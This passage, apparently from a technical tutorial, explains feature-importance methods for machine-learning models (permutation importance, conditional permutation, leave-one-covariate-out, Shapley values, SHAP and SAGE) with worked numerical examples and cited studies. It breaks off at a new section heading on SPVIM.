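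How much they inflate it depends on the network. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (April 2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues reran the ten-input simulation with new software, 50 repetitions and fresh test data. At a correlation of 0.9, shuffling again inflated the random forest's scores for X₁ and X₂, but the neural network's scores stayed close to their values for independent inputs. The neural network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear equation almost exactly. A network that continues the same straight line beyond the data makes no extrapolation error. But an analyst with real data doesn't know the true equation, and a low test error shows only that the network is accurate where there are data.

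A model can also be accurate on ordinary data and fail badly after shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms, which multiply pairs of inputs, to 506 records of house prices in Boston. It explained about 92% of the variance in prices on test data. Shuffling one input, the share of land zoned for large residential lots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is about 84, so the model did much worse after shuffling than if it had predicted the average price for every house. Knowing an input can't reduce the squared error by more than the total variance, so most of the increase must come from the model's behaviour on implausible combinations of inputs.

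### Model reliance

A defender of shuffling can reply that the forest's score for X₂ in the two-input example is correct, because the forest does use X₂ and its predictions would get worse if X₂ stopped varying with X₁. On this view, the score describes the model accurately, and the mistake is to read it as a description of the data.

The formal definition of model reliance supports the reply. Fisher and colleagues take two independent examples, a and b, and compute the loss when the model receives input j from a and everything else from b:

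e_switch(f) = E[ L(Y⁽ᵇ⁾, f(Xⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾, X₋ⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾)) ]

They divide this by the ordinary expected loss:

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

The switch removes all of the input's information about the outcome while preserving the distribution of its values. Subtracting the ordinary loss instead of dividing by it gives permutation importance. The two versions rank the inputs of one model identically, but the ratio also depends on how noisy the outcome is. In the three-input example, the ratio for X₁ is 5.5 when the noise variance is 1 and 46 when it is 0.1. A ratio below 1 means scrambling the input improves the predictions. This can happen if a model's predictions rise with an input that actually lowers the outcome.

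To estimate e_switch, Fisher and colleagues replace each example's value of input j with the value from every other example in turn. A single random shuffle approximates this, but on average it leaves one example with its own value, which slightly understates the loss. Using every pair takes nearly 4 million predictions per input for 2,000 examples. They also give an estimate that needs fewer predictions, which splits the data in half and swaps the input's values between the halves.

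Permutation importance can be useful even when shuffling produces implausible examples. Fisher and colleagues suggest using such measures to find inputs that need precise measurement, or situations in which a model may fail. For example, a faulty sensor that returns readings from the wrong days gives the network shuffled data, and permutation importance measures how much this worsens the network's predictions.

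The reply is less convincing when shuffling produces combinations of inputs that can't occur, such as a pregnant man, because the network's error on them doesn't affect its accuracy for real patients. The reply also doesn't help a scientist who wants to learn from the model which inputs affect the outcome, which is the use that Hooker and Mentch criticise.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation keeps the trained network but replaces input j only with values that are plausible given the other inputs. One common way to produce these values is to fit a regression that predicts input j from the other inputs. The residual, which is the actual value minus the predicted one, is the part the other inputs can't account for. The analyst shuffles the residuals across examples and adds them back to the predictions.

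In the three-input example, the replacement for X₁ is 0.9 X₂ plus the residual from another example. A high X₂ still comes with a high X₁, but the part of X₁ that isn't predictable from X₂ is now random. That part has variance 0.19, so the difference between the old and new values of X₁ has variance 0.38, and the score for X₁ is 2.25 × 0.38 = 0.86.

| Input | Ordinary shuffling | Conditional permutation |
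|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 4.50 | 0.86 |
| X₂ | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| X₃ | 2.00 | 2.00 |

X₃ now ranks first, as it did when the model was retrained without each input in turn, and every score is twice the retraining score. For nonlinear models too, the score is twice the input's conditional importance if the model is optimal under squared error and the replacement values follow the correct conditional distribution. The factor of two arises because each altered example uses a single random replacement. It disappears if the analyst first averages the predictions over many replacements, as in the earlier calculation that gave 0.43 for X₁ from the trained network.

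The method therefore estimates population importance without a second predictor, but it needs a model of each input given the others. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou state this requirement in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, the later journal version of the 2019 paper: "variable importance requires at least one more model". For a large network and a table with a hundred columns, fitting a hundred small regressions usually takes much less compute than training the network a hundred times.

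If the network is not optimal, the score again measures how much the network relies on an input, but counts only the information that input j alone provides. If the network ignores X₁, X₁ scores zero no matter how carefully the analyst chooses the replacements.

Conditional permutation also fails to recover the coefficients in the ten-input simulation. At a correlation of 0.9, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correct conditional score for X₁ and X₂ is about 0.033, down from 0.167 when the inputs are independent. Both therefore score below X₇, which has half their coefficient. Hooker and Mentch found the same pattern when they drew replacements from the exact conditional distribution, known because they had generated the data. They call it a compensation effect, since each input can partly make up for the loss of the other. In a linear model, the analyst can undo it by dividing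 the score by the variance of the residuals. Conditional permutation thus ranks the pair low by design, whereas ordinary shuffling ranked it too high for some models. An analyst who wants the coefficients could instead use an index that Borgonovo and colleagues tested, which averages the squared rate of change in the prediction as an input moves between neighbouring values. It gave the first five inputs equal importance at both correlations.

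The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that draws replacement values that are plausible given a set of other inputs the analyst chooses. This is ordinary shuffling if the set is empty and conditional permutation if it contains all the other inputs, and any other choice falls between the two. A doctor could use it to ask what a scan adds to a patient's age and sex, without accounting for other test results that depend on the same disease.

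### How accurate the replacements are

The accuracy of conditional permutation depends on the values it substitutes. Burk and colleagues offer four ways of generating them:

- A multivariate normal distribution is fast and simple, but handles only continuous inputs.
- Conditional inference trees, which group examples with similar values of the other inputs, also handle categories.
- Adversarial random forests can model more complicated relationships among mixed inputs, at a higher computational cost.
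- Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the inputs that preserve the correlations among them. They come with a statistical test, but few implementations handle mixed data.

Shuffling residuals can produce values outside the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues found this when they generated two inputs between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95. An input predicted to be 0.98, for instance, can receive a residual of 0.1, which gives 1.08. To keep the new values within the observed range, they convert each input to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert the results back. They prove that the altered data have the same distribution as the original if the dependence between inputs follows a Gaussian copula, a model that joins the inputs through correlated normal variables.

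In the ten-input simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the corrected method came very close to the true conditional scores for the neural network and the linear regression. The random forest's scores were more variable. The test was favourable because the simulation generated the correlated inputs with a Gaussian copula, which met the method's main assumption exactly.

The choice of replacements mattered a great deal on the Boston data, which are harder. For the regression with interactions, the score for large-lot zoning fell from about 220 to 0.72 with the corrected residuals, but only to 54 with knockoffs generated on the same normal scale. Nobody knows the true value for real data, but 54 would be well over half the variance of the prices, and the regression's mean squared error was only about 7. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of the model's predictions before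 and after the replacement. Here, ordinary shuffling produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and the corrected residuals removed most of it.

For the neural network on the same data, the ordinary score for access to highways was about four times the conditional one. Correlated inputs should score lower under conditional permutation even if the network extrapolates perfectly, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether extrapolation inflated the ordinary score.

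The method is more dependable for deciding whether an input adds anything at all. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) describes a 2025 result called double robustness, which means that the method can recognise an irrelevant input if either the network or the model of the inputs is good. Suppose input j adds nothing once the others are known. A good network's predictions don't depend on it, so even badly chosen replacements leave them unchanged. If the replacements are good, the altered examples have the same distribution as real ones, and a network that wrongly uses the input does no worse on them, provided the examples are new to it. The forest in the two-input example would therefore give X₂ a conditional score of about zero on new data, even though it splits on X₂. Double robustness does not extend to the size of a relevant input's score.

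Testing on new examples means holding some back from training, which weakens the analysis when data are scarce. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by creating two sets of replacement values for input j. They predict the first set from the remaining inputs, and the second from the remaining inputs and the outcome. If input j is irrelevant, knowing the outcome doesn't help to predict it, so both sets have the same distribution and the network's losses on them differ only by chance. If it matters, the second set is closer to the real values and its losses tend to be lower. A standard paired test on the losses then gives a p-value, even for examples used to train the network. The control of false positives is exact only when both regressions are known. For estimated regressions, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two sets of losses converge in distribution when the input is irrelevant,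 and they conjecture that the control of false positives carries over as the estimates improve.

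## Training again without the input: leave-one-covariate-out

In the bicycle-rental example from Ewald and colleagues, four of the random forest's inputs ranked in the top six by both permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO): temperature, humidity, season and a counter of the days since the start of 2011. The other two were year and month by permutation importance, and wind speed and general weather conditions by LOCO. The day counter ranked first by permutation importance and sixth by LOCO.

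The scores also differed in size. The forest's typical error was 623 rentals, or a mean squared error of about 388,000. The permutation chart's axis extends to about 900,000 and the LOCO chart's to about 100,000. Shuffling the top input therefore more than tripled the mean squared error, while retraining without the top input raised it by roughly 30%.

The calendar columns explain much of the disagreement. According to Effector's *Bike-Sharing Dataset*, a page of software documentation, the data come from 2011 and 2012, so the day counter alone fixes the year and the month. A forest trained without the year column can separate the two years with a single split on the counter. The forest that already uses the year column can't adjust in this way when an analyst shuffles it. No calendar column gives the wind speed on a particular day, so a retrained forest can't fully replace that input. Ewald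 and colleagues likewise say that the inputs at the top of the permutation list tend to share information with other inputs. (Their discussion of the LOCO results names month and weekday instead of humidity and the day counter, which doesn't match their chart.)

### The procedure

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues introduced LOCO in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), a paper mainly about prediction intervals. The calculation has four steps:

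1. Split the examples into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the full model on all p inputs.
3. For each input j, delete its column and train a reduced model on the other p − 1 columns, with the same training examples, algorithm and settings.
4. Compute every model's average loss on the held-out examples, and subtract the full model's loss from each reduced model's loss.

In symbols, the score estimates

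LOCOⱼ = E[ L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

where f₋ⱼ is the model trained without input j. Nothing in the formula depends on decision trees. In a neural network, deleting a column removes the weights that connect that input to the first layer, and the rest of the architecture can stay the same.

The bicycle data need 13 trainings, one for the full model and one with each of the 12 inputs left out. Repeating the analysis on five random splits takes 65. Burk and colleagues also recommend several refits when training involves chance, as it does for networks, which usually start from random weights. Fitting every model ten times on each split would bring the total to 650. This takes little computing for a forest on 731 rows, but a network that trains in a day would need 650 days of computing. The trainings can run in parallel, and approximating the networks with an input left out, instead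 of training them from scratch, reduces the total computing.

### Near-duplicates and groups

LOCO gives low scores to inputs that can stand in for each other. Ewald and colleagues simulated an outcome that follows the equation

Y = X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ + noise

X₅ is independent of the other inputs. X₄ is a copy of X₃ with a small random error, whose standard deviation is 0.1, and X₃ has no effect of its own. Two further inputs are irrelevant. For the true equation under squared error, the scores are:

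| Removed | Permutation importance | LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| X₃ | 0 | 0 |
| X₄ | 4.04 | 0.02 |
| X₅ | 4.02 | 2.01 |
| X₃ and X₄ together | 4.04 | 2.02 |

X₄ and X₅ play the same role in the equation, but the LOCO score of X₄ is only 1% of the score of X₅, because a model trained without X₄ can use X₃ instead. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interactions and a random forest on 7,000 simulated examples, and in both cases LOCO identified only X₅ as important. An analyst who then deleted every low-scoring column would lose both X₃ and X₄, and about two thirds of the explainable variance.

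The same risk arises in Molnar's textbook chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* (LOFO is another name for LOCO), which trains a forest to predict the sex of penguins from body measurements. It finds that the forest could do without species and without flipper length. But each score comes from deleting one column on its own, and these two columns share information because Gentoo penguins have longer flippers than the other species in the data. It is safer to delete one column, retrain, and score the remaining columns again before deleting another.

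The other remedy is to remove related inputs as a group. The group's score is the loss of a model trained without it, minus the loss of the full model. In the bicycle data, grouping all the calendar columns together and all the weather columns together would take three trainings instead of 13. Grouping is essential when several columns encode one category. If four yes-or-no columns represent the seasons, any three determine the fourth, so deleting one column removes no information.

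A group's population importance is at least as large as that of any of its members. If a group's estimated score is lower than the score for one of its members, chance or poor training has affected the results. A negative score also suggests one of these problems.

An analyst can also start from a small set of inputs and measure the effect of adding one. Leave-one-covariate-in compares a model trained on a single input with a constant prediction. In the simulation, X₃ would score 1 and X₄ would score 1.01. Burk and colleagues consider this method rarely useful for single inputs, because simpler measures of association serve the same purpose, but more useful for groups. Retraining can also answer the earlier question of what a scan adds to a patient's age and sex, by comparing a model trained on those two inputs with one that also receives the scan.

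### What a nonzero score implies

Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero LOCO score implies conditional dependence, meaning that the input carries information about the outcome beyond what all the other inputs provide. The result requires that the loss be squared error or cross-entropy, and that both the full and the reduced model be the best possible predictors for that loss.

Season in the bicycle data shows why the second condition matters. The day counter determines the season exactly, so season adds nothing to the best possible prediction and its population importance is zero. Yet its LOCO score was among the six highest. If this isn't chance, the likely reason is that a forest predicts better with a ready-made season column than when it has to reconstruct the seasons from several splits on the counter. Ewald and colleagues conclude from the scores that season and the other inputs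 are conditionally associated with rentals, but this can't be true of season.

Season's score can still be useful. Besides model reliance and population importance, Burk and colleagues define an input's importance to a learning algorithm trained on a given amount of data. Season may well help a forest trained on only 731 days. An owner who plans to keep using forests on data of this size would have a reason to keep the column, even though a scientist shouldn't infer from the score that it contains extra information.

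Under squared error, an input can have a LOCO score of zero even when the target depends on it. Suppose two bus routes both take 20 minutes on average, but journey times vary much more on one. Knowing the route helps predict how much journey times vary, but not their mean. The best model under squared error predicts only the mean, so the route's score is zero. Under cross-entropy, the best model predicts the probability of every class, so a score of zero does imply that the input adds no information.

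If conditional permutation draws replacement values from the correct distribution, a nonzero score implies conditional dependence without any assumption about the predictive model. Ewald and colleagues say it is unclear whether conditional permutation or LOCO is better in practice. Neither method shows that changing the input would change the outcome. For example, a symptom can help predict a disease even if treating the symptom has no effect on the disease.

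### A test for two trained models

Because the scores come from a limited number of held-out examples, an input can score above zero by luck. To test for this, Lei and colleagues subtract the full model's absolute error from the reduced model's on each example. If the input does not affect the error on a typical example, positive and negative differences should be about equally common. If 62 of 100 held-out days have a larger error without the input, the sign test gives a probability of about 1% that 62 or more would do so by chance. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes the sizes of the differences into account.

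The sign test can miss an input that matters a lot but only rarely. If an input prevents huge errors on five days out of 100, removing it may raise the average loss substantially, but five days are too few to change the balance of signs. The test's conclusion also applies only to the two models the analyst trained. A different training set, or different starting weights in a network, could give another result.

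### A confidence interval for population importance

In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) worked out when the same comparison can support conclusions about the population. They extended the conditional importance defined earlier to sets of inputs and to other measures V(f) of how well a predictor f performs, such as the share of cases it classifies correctly. To estimate this importance, the analyst trains a full and a reduced model by any suitable method, including deep learning, and takes the difference in their performance.

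The estimate of V(f₀), the performance of the best possible predictor f₀, has two main sources of error. First, a finite set of n examples never matches the population exactly, which causes an error of order n^(−1/2). Second, the trained model falls short of f₀. Because V is at its maximum at f₀, its slope there is zero, and the resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to the square of the distance between the two predictors. The second error therefore need not dominate, even though flexible models usually approach f₀ more slowly than n^(−1/2).

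This is why the model's error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The square of such an error shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), so it eventually becomes negligible beside the sampling error. With 10,000 examples, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. If a network's predictions differ from the best ones by a root-mean-square error of 0.1, its excess risk is 0.01, which is as large as the sampling error and too large to ignore. Halving n^(−1/4) takes sixteen times as many examples. Both models have to meet the condition, and nobody can check it directly because the best predictor is unknown. Critics argue that large networks often fail it.

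The theorem has other conditions, including a limit on how complicated the fitted functions can be. Cross-validation relaxes this limit by measuring each example's loss with models that did not train on it. When the conditions hold, the interval is simple to compute. For squared error, the analyst takes the difference in loss for each example:

dᵢ = (Yᵢ − f₋ⱼ(Xᵢ))² − (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))²

The average of these differences is the score, and its standard error is √(Var(d)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. If the score is a share of explained variance, the formula needs a further term, because the analyst also has to estimate the variance of the outcome.

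In the three-input example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and both models are perfect. The variance of the differences for X₁ is then 2.08. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.046, and an interval centred on the true score runs from 0.34 to 0.52.

### Why zero is a special case

The interval fails for an input whose importance is exactly zero, often the case an analyst most wants to test. The best predictors with and without the input are then identical, so all the differences dᵢ and their variance are zero. Real models still differ slightly because training is imperfect. That error is assumed to be negligible, but here it is the only source of the differences, and it may not be normally distributed. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that this makes an ordinary t-test invalid.

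Williamson and colleagues solve this by sample splitting, measuring the full model's performance on one part of the data and the reduced model's on another. The two averages then vary independently, so their difference has a positive variance even if the models are identical. But the noise in the outcomes no longer cancels. The table gives standard errors for perfect models with normal noise of variance 1 and 1,000 examples (500 per model in the split version).

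| True importance | Same examples for both models | Separate examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (X₁) | 0.046 | 0.110 |
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.089 |

An importance of 0.05 is more than three standard errors from zero when both models use the same examples, but only about half a standard error when they use separate examples, in which case a test would usually miss it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report a substantial loss of power in practice. They also describe a correction by Verdinelli and Wasserman that uses the same examples for both models and adds a term of order n^(−1/2) to make up for the vanishing variance. The resulting test is conservative, so it too tends to miss small effects.

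### Training noise and settings

A larger held-out set lets us measure each model's loss more precisely, but it doesn't remove the variation between trainings. Suppose a network's risk has a standard deviation of 0.01 across retrainings from new starting weights, and an input's true importance is 0.005. The difference between one full and one reduced network is then mostly noise. Averaging 32 trainings of each reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.0025, which is still half the size of the effect. A useful check is to add a column of random numbers to the data and compute its LOCO score several times. If a real input's score falls in the same range, it isn't evidence that the input matters.

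Training settings can bias the score as well. Ewald and colleagues define LOCO with the learning algorithm and its settings held fixed, and analysts have usually tuned those settings for the full model. If the settings suit the reduced model less well, the extra error this causes counts as importance. In the three-input example, an excess risk of 0.1 in the network trained without X₂ would raise that input's score from 0.27 to 0.37. Default settings don't guarantee a fair comparison either. In the R package randomForest, a regression forest by default considers a third of the inputs at each split, rounded down, so it considers four inputs out of 12 but only three out of 11.

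The obvious remedy is to tune every model separately, which Williamson and colleagues allow. Trying 20 combinations of settings for each of the 13 bicycle models would take 260 trainings. Williamson and colleagues' software goes further by combining several learning algorithms into one predictor. Ewald and colleagues understand this choice, since the theory requires the best possible predictor, but they doubt that the gain is always worth the extra computation and complexity.

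### Corrected tests and semi-knockoffs

Repeating the whole analysis on many random splits captures variation from both the data and the training. The difficulty is that the splits reuse the same examples, so their scores are not independent and an ordinary t-test is overconfident. *xplainfi*, the R package by Burk and colleagues, includes a correction that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003. An ordinary test over m splits multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/m. The corrected test multiplies it by

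1/m + n_test/n_train

Burk and colleagues cite as recommended a design with 25 splits that each use 90% of the examples for training. With these splits, the correction raises the factor from 0.04 to 0.15 and almost doubles the standard error. This design would need 325 trainings on the bicycle data. Burk and colleagues caution that nobody has specifically investigated how well the correction works for LOCO.

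The package also extends the test by Lei and colleagues to other losses. With either test, scoring many inputs raises the chance of a false positive. If none of the inputs matters, 12 independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Burk and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni-Holm correction when avoiding any false positive is the priority. It requires the smallest of 12 p-values to be below 0.0042. For exploratory work, they suggest limiting the expected share of false positives among the inputs that pass.

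Semi-knockoffs avoid retraining the network. The method compares one trained network's losses on two sets of replacement values, one of which is generated using the outcome. For 12 inputs, this means fitting 24 regressions, which can be simple, instead of training 12 more networks.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared Semi-knockoffs with several versions of LOCO on simulated data with 300 examples and 50 correlated inputs. When about a quarter of the inputs affected the outcome, LOCO with sample splitting produced too many false positives, because its guarantee holds only for large samples. The other corrected versions found few of the relevant inputs. In a harder test, the outcome depended on one input, and an irrelevant input was a noisy copy of it. The predictor was a neural network that explained about 58% of the variance. Semi-knockoffs, averaged over five shuffles of the residuals,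 detected the relevant input more often than any other method tested.

They also analysed breast cancer data, where the relevant inputs are unknown. They added an artificial input that was correlated with the real ones but had no effect, to estimate the false positive rate. The method controlled that rate and still identified relevant inputs with forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

A p-value from semi-knockoffs doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose without the input, so an owner deciding whether to pay for a sensor still needs an estimate such as LOCO. Like LOCO, semi-knockoffs could miss the joint importance of X₃ and X₄ in the near-duplicate simulation if the analyst tests them one at a time.

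## Shapley values: from one model per subset of inputs to a single model

Methods that remove one input at a time, such as LOCO, can give every input a score of zero even when those inputs alone determine the output. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". If we hide either value, the result is still certain to be 1 because of the other, so both values score zero.

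The problem disappears if we also consider hiding both values. If each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the result is 1 with probability ¾. Revealing either value raises the probability to 1, so the value we reveal first adds ¼ and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each value contributes ⅛.

This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way for the players in a cooperative game to divide what they earn together. Here the inputs are the players, and v(S) is what the inputs in S earn. With p inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

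φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what j adds to S. The first is the share of all p! orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. Shapley proved that no other rule has all of these properties:

- The scores add up to v(all inputs) − v(∅).
- Two inputs that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
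- An input that adds nothing to any subset scores zero.
- If v is the sum of two games, each input's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

In the three-input example, where X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, v({1}) = 6.66, v({2}) = 6.50 and v({1,2}) = 6.93. In half of the orders, X₁ comes before X₂ and adds 6.66. In the other half it adds only 6.93 − 6.50 = 0.43, so its Shapley value is 3.54. X₃ adds 1 in every order.

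| Input | Added first | Added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 6.66 | 0.43 | 3.54 |
| X₂ | 6.50 | 0.27 | 3.39 |
| X₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 14.16 | 1.70 | 7.93 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the explainable variance, 7.93. They divide the credit for the correlated pair's common information between the two inputs, whereas LOCO gives that credit to neither.

Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they are not necessarily a good guide to which inputs to keep. An owner who can keep only two of the three inputs might choose X₁ and X₂, which have the highest Shapley values. Together they explain 6.93, but X₁ and X₃ would explain 7.66. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that Shapley's properties don't by themselves make the scores suitable for selecting inputs.

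### A separate model for every subset

In *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (2009), Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja computed local Shapley values by retraining the classifier on each subset of the inputs. They used each new model to classify the example they wanted to explain. The value of a subset was the change in the predicted probability relative to a model with no inputs.

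Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have 1,048,576. The empty subset needs no training because its best prediction is a constant. If each network trains in one minute, training on all the other subsets takes about 17 hours for ten inputs and about two years for 20. LOCO would need 21 trainings for 20 inputs.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that retraining also requires the original training data and makes the scores depend on the learning algorithm as well as on the classifier. This dependence matters when the aim is to explain a network already in use. Suppose the network computes 2.55 X₂ + X₃ and ignores X₁. A new network trained on X₁ alone would still predict well, so X₁ would get a high score.

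### Simulating missing inputs in one model

In the 2010 version of the method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the original classifier and averaged its predictions over the possible values of the missing inputs, treating all values as equally likely. Doing this exactly for every subset would still take too long, so they estimated the Shapley values by sampling. To find the contribution of input j to the prediction for an example x, the algorithm repeats these steps:

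1. Draw a random order of the inputs and a random example y.
2. Make a copy of y in which input j, and every input before it in the order, takes its value from x.
3. Make a second copy that is the same except that input j keeps its value from y.
4. Subtract the classifier's prediction for the second copy from its prediction for the first.

The average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value. For a classifier that returns probabilities, about 65,000 repetitions per input are enough, even in the worst case, to bring the error below 0.01 with 99% probability, regardless of the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is at most 1.3 million repetitions, or 2.6 million forward passes, and no further training.

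Fewer repetitions were usually enough. In tests on synthetic data, about 1,000 per input gave a reasonably small error, and more than 10,000 gave results very close to the exact values. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time, but explaining one prediction of a boosted classifier took more than an hour on a dataset of irregular heartbeats with 279 inputs.

Because the classifier stays fixed, the scores describe what it has learned, whether or not that is correct. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a support vector machine, another type of classifier, on data in which no input was related to the outcome. It overfitted the data, and the scores showed which input values its predictions wrongly depended on. They also compared two models' predictions for the same Titanic passenger, a woman travelling in third class. A neural network gave her a lower chance of survival than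 a simpler classifier did, because her class lowered its prediction much more.

The assumption that all values are equally likely is unrealistic for most data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later defined the value of a subset as the model's expected prediction given the inputs in it (*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, 2013). To make this practical to compute, they assumed that the inputs were independent. They also improved the sampling by using more repetitions for inputs whose differences varied most. An experiment with 122 participants suggested that the explanations improved people's understanding of a model.

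### SHAP and its relation to LIME

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to the Shapley values of the model's expected prediction, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. They also modified LIME, an existing method for explaining individual predictions, to estimate the scores of all the inputs in a single regression.

LIME switches parts of an example on and off at random and records the model's output for each combination. For a text, the parts can be words. For an image, they are patches of similar pixels, and a patch that is off takes the average colour of its neighbours. LIME then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which parts are on, and uses the coefficients as the scores. The fit gives more weight to combinations close to the original example and penalises complicated explanations.

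LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and they don't generally produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression does produce them if it has no penalty and gives each subset S the weight

π(S) = (p − 1) / [ C(p, |S|) × |S| × (p − |S|) ]

where C(p, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten inputs, a subset of one or nine inputs has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has a weight of 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets. In practice, this means that the scores must add up exactly to the difference between the model's prediction for the example and its average prediction.

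For "1 OR 1", each value on its own raises the prediction by ¼, so the regression would give each a score of ¼ if their sum were unconstrained. But the scores must add up to the effect of the two values together, which is also only ¼. The closest scores that do so are ⅛ and ⅛, the same as before.

With LIME's own weights, the scores may not add up to the right total. They can also break a rule that Lundberg and Lee call consistency. Under this rule, if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's score must not fall.

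With more than about 20 inputs, the regression uses a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee report that the regression needs fewer runs of the model than estimating each input's score separately to reach similar accuracy. For neural networks, they also propose Deep SHAP, which passes scores back through the layers as DeepLIFT does, with the average input as the baseline. Deep SHAP is faster, but it treats the inputs as independent and replaces the network's nonlinear parts with linear approximations.

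### Applying the formula to loss: SAGE

SHAP explains the model's output for one example. To rank inputs globally, analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset. Ewald and colleagues point out that these averages never use the true outcomes. The support vector machine that overfitted meaningless data would have large average absolute SHAP values, even though none of its inputs helps predict the outcome.

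SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss instead. Let f_S be the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The value of S is the fall in expected loss compared with f_∅, the model's average prediction when no inputs are known:

v_f(S) = E[ L(Y, f_∅) ] − E[ L(Y, f_S(X_S)) ]

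The scores add up to the model's improvement over its average prediction. For the overfitted classifier, this sum would be about zero or negative on new data. SAGE values also equal the average of local Shapley values computed on each example's loss, but estimating them that way requires explaining every example separately. Covert and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new example and a new order of the inputs at each step. The variance of the estimates falls in proportion to the number of steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

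### Marginal and conditional filling-in

Both SHAP and SAGE need values for the missing inputs. Marginal filling-in draws them from the whole dataset, while conditional filling-in draws them only from values that are plausible given the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional filling-in but approximate it with marginal filling-in, which is exact only if the inputs are independent. The practical algorithm for SAGE uses the same approximation.

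Marginal and conditional filling-in can give different scores for the same prediction. For the network that computes 1.5 X₁ + 1.2 X₂ + X₃, and an example in which X₁ and X₂ are both 1, marginal filling-in gives SHAP values of 1.5 for X₁ and 1.2 for X₂. Each value is the input's coefficient times the input's difference from its average. Conditional filling-in gives 1.365 and 1.335, because each input also gets credit for what it reveals about the other.

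The difference is larger for the network that computes 2.55 X₂ + X₃, which predicts almost as well without using X₁. These are the SAGE values of both networks under squared error:

| Network | Filling-in | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 X₁ + 1.2 X₂ + X₃ | Conditional | 3.54 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 X₁ + 1.2 X₂ + X₃ | Marginal | 3.87 | 3.06 | 1.00 |
| 2.55 X₂ + X₃ | Conditional | 3.29 | 3.21 | 1.00 |
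| 2.55 X₂ + X₃ | Marginal | 0.00 | 6.50 | 1.00 |

X₁ ranks first with conditional filling-in, even though the network ignores it. X₁ alone is enough to guess X₂ well, and therefore the network's prediction. That guess happens to be slightly closer to the true outcome than the prediction from X₂. With marginal filling-in, X₁ scores zero.

Suppose X₁ is a person's race and X₂ is a closely related input, such as a postcode. An auditor who wants to know whether the network reads the race column needs marginal filling-in. Conditional filling-in would give race a high score, which would wrongly suggest that the network reads that column but could alert the auditor that the postcode is acting as a proxy. *The Explanation Game* criticises SHAP in its abstract for a formulation that can give substantial credit to inputs that play no role in the model. Covert and colleagues accept that SAGE can do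 this too, but say it may sometimes be desirable. They describe the marginal version as closer to the model's mechanism and further from the information each input carries.

Marginal filling-in has the same weakness as ordinary shuffling, since its scores depend partly on how the network extrapolates. Conditional filling-in is better for estimating population importance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen note that, under squared error, conditional SAGE approaches the population Shapley value as the network approaches the best predictor. This is why the first network's conditional scores in the table match the values from retraining. But the analyst has to model the missing inputs for every subset of known ones, whereas conditional permutation needs only one model per input. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen generated their own data, so they could draw the missing values from the exact distribution. Even so,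 they computed SAGE only for datasets with ten inputs, because 50 would have required too much computation. They do not establish how accurate the scores would be if the distribution had to be estimated.

### Retraining on a sample of subsets: SPVIM

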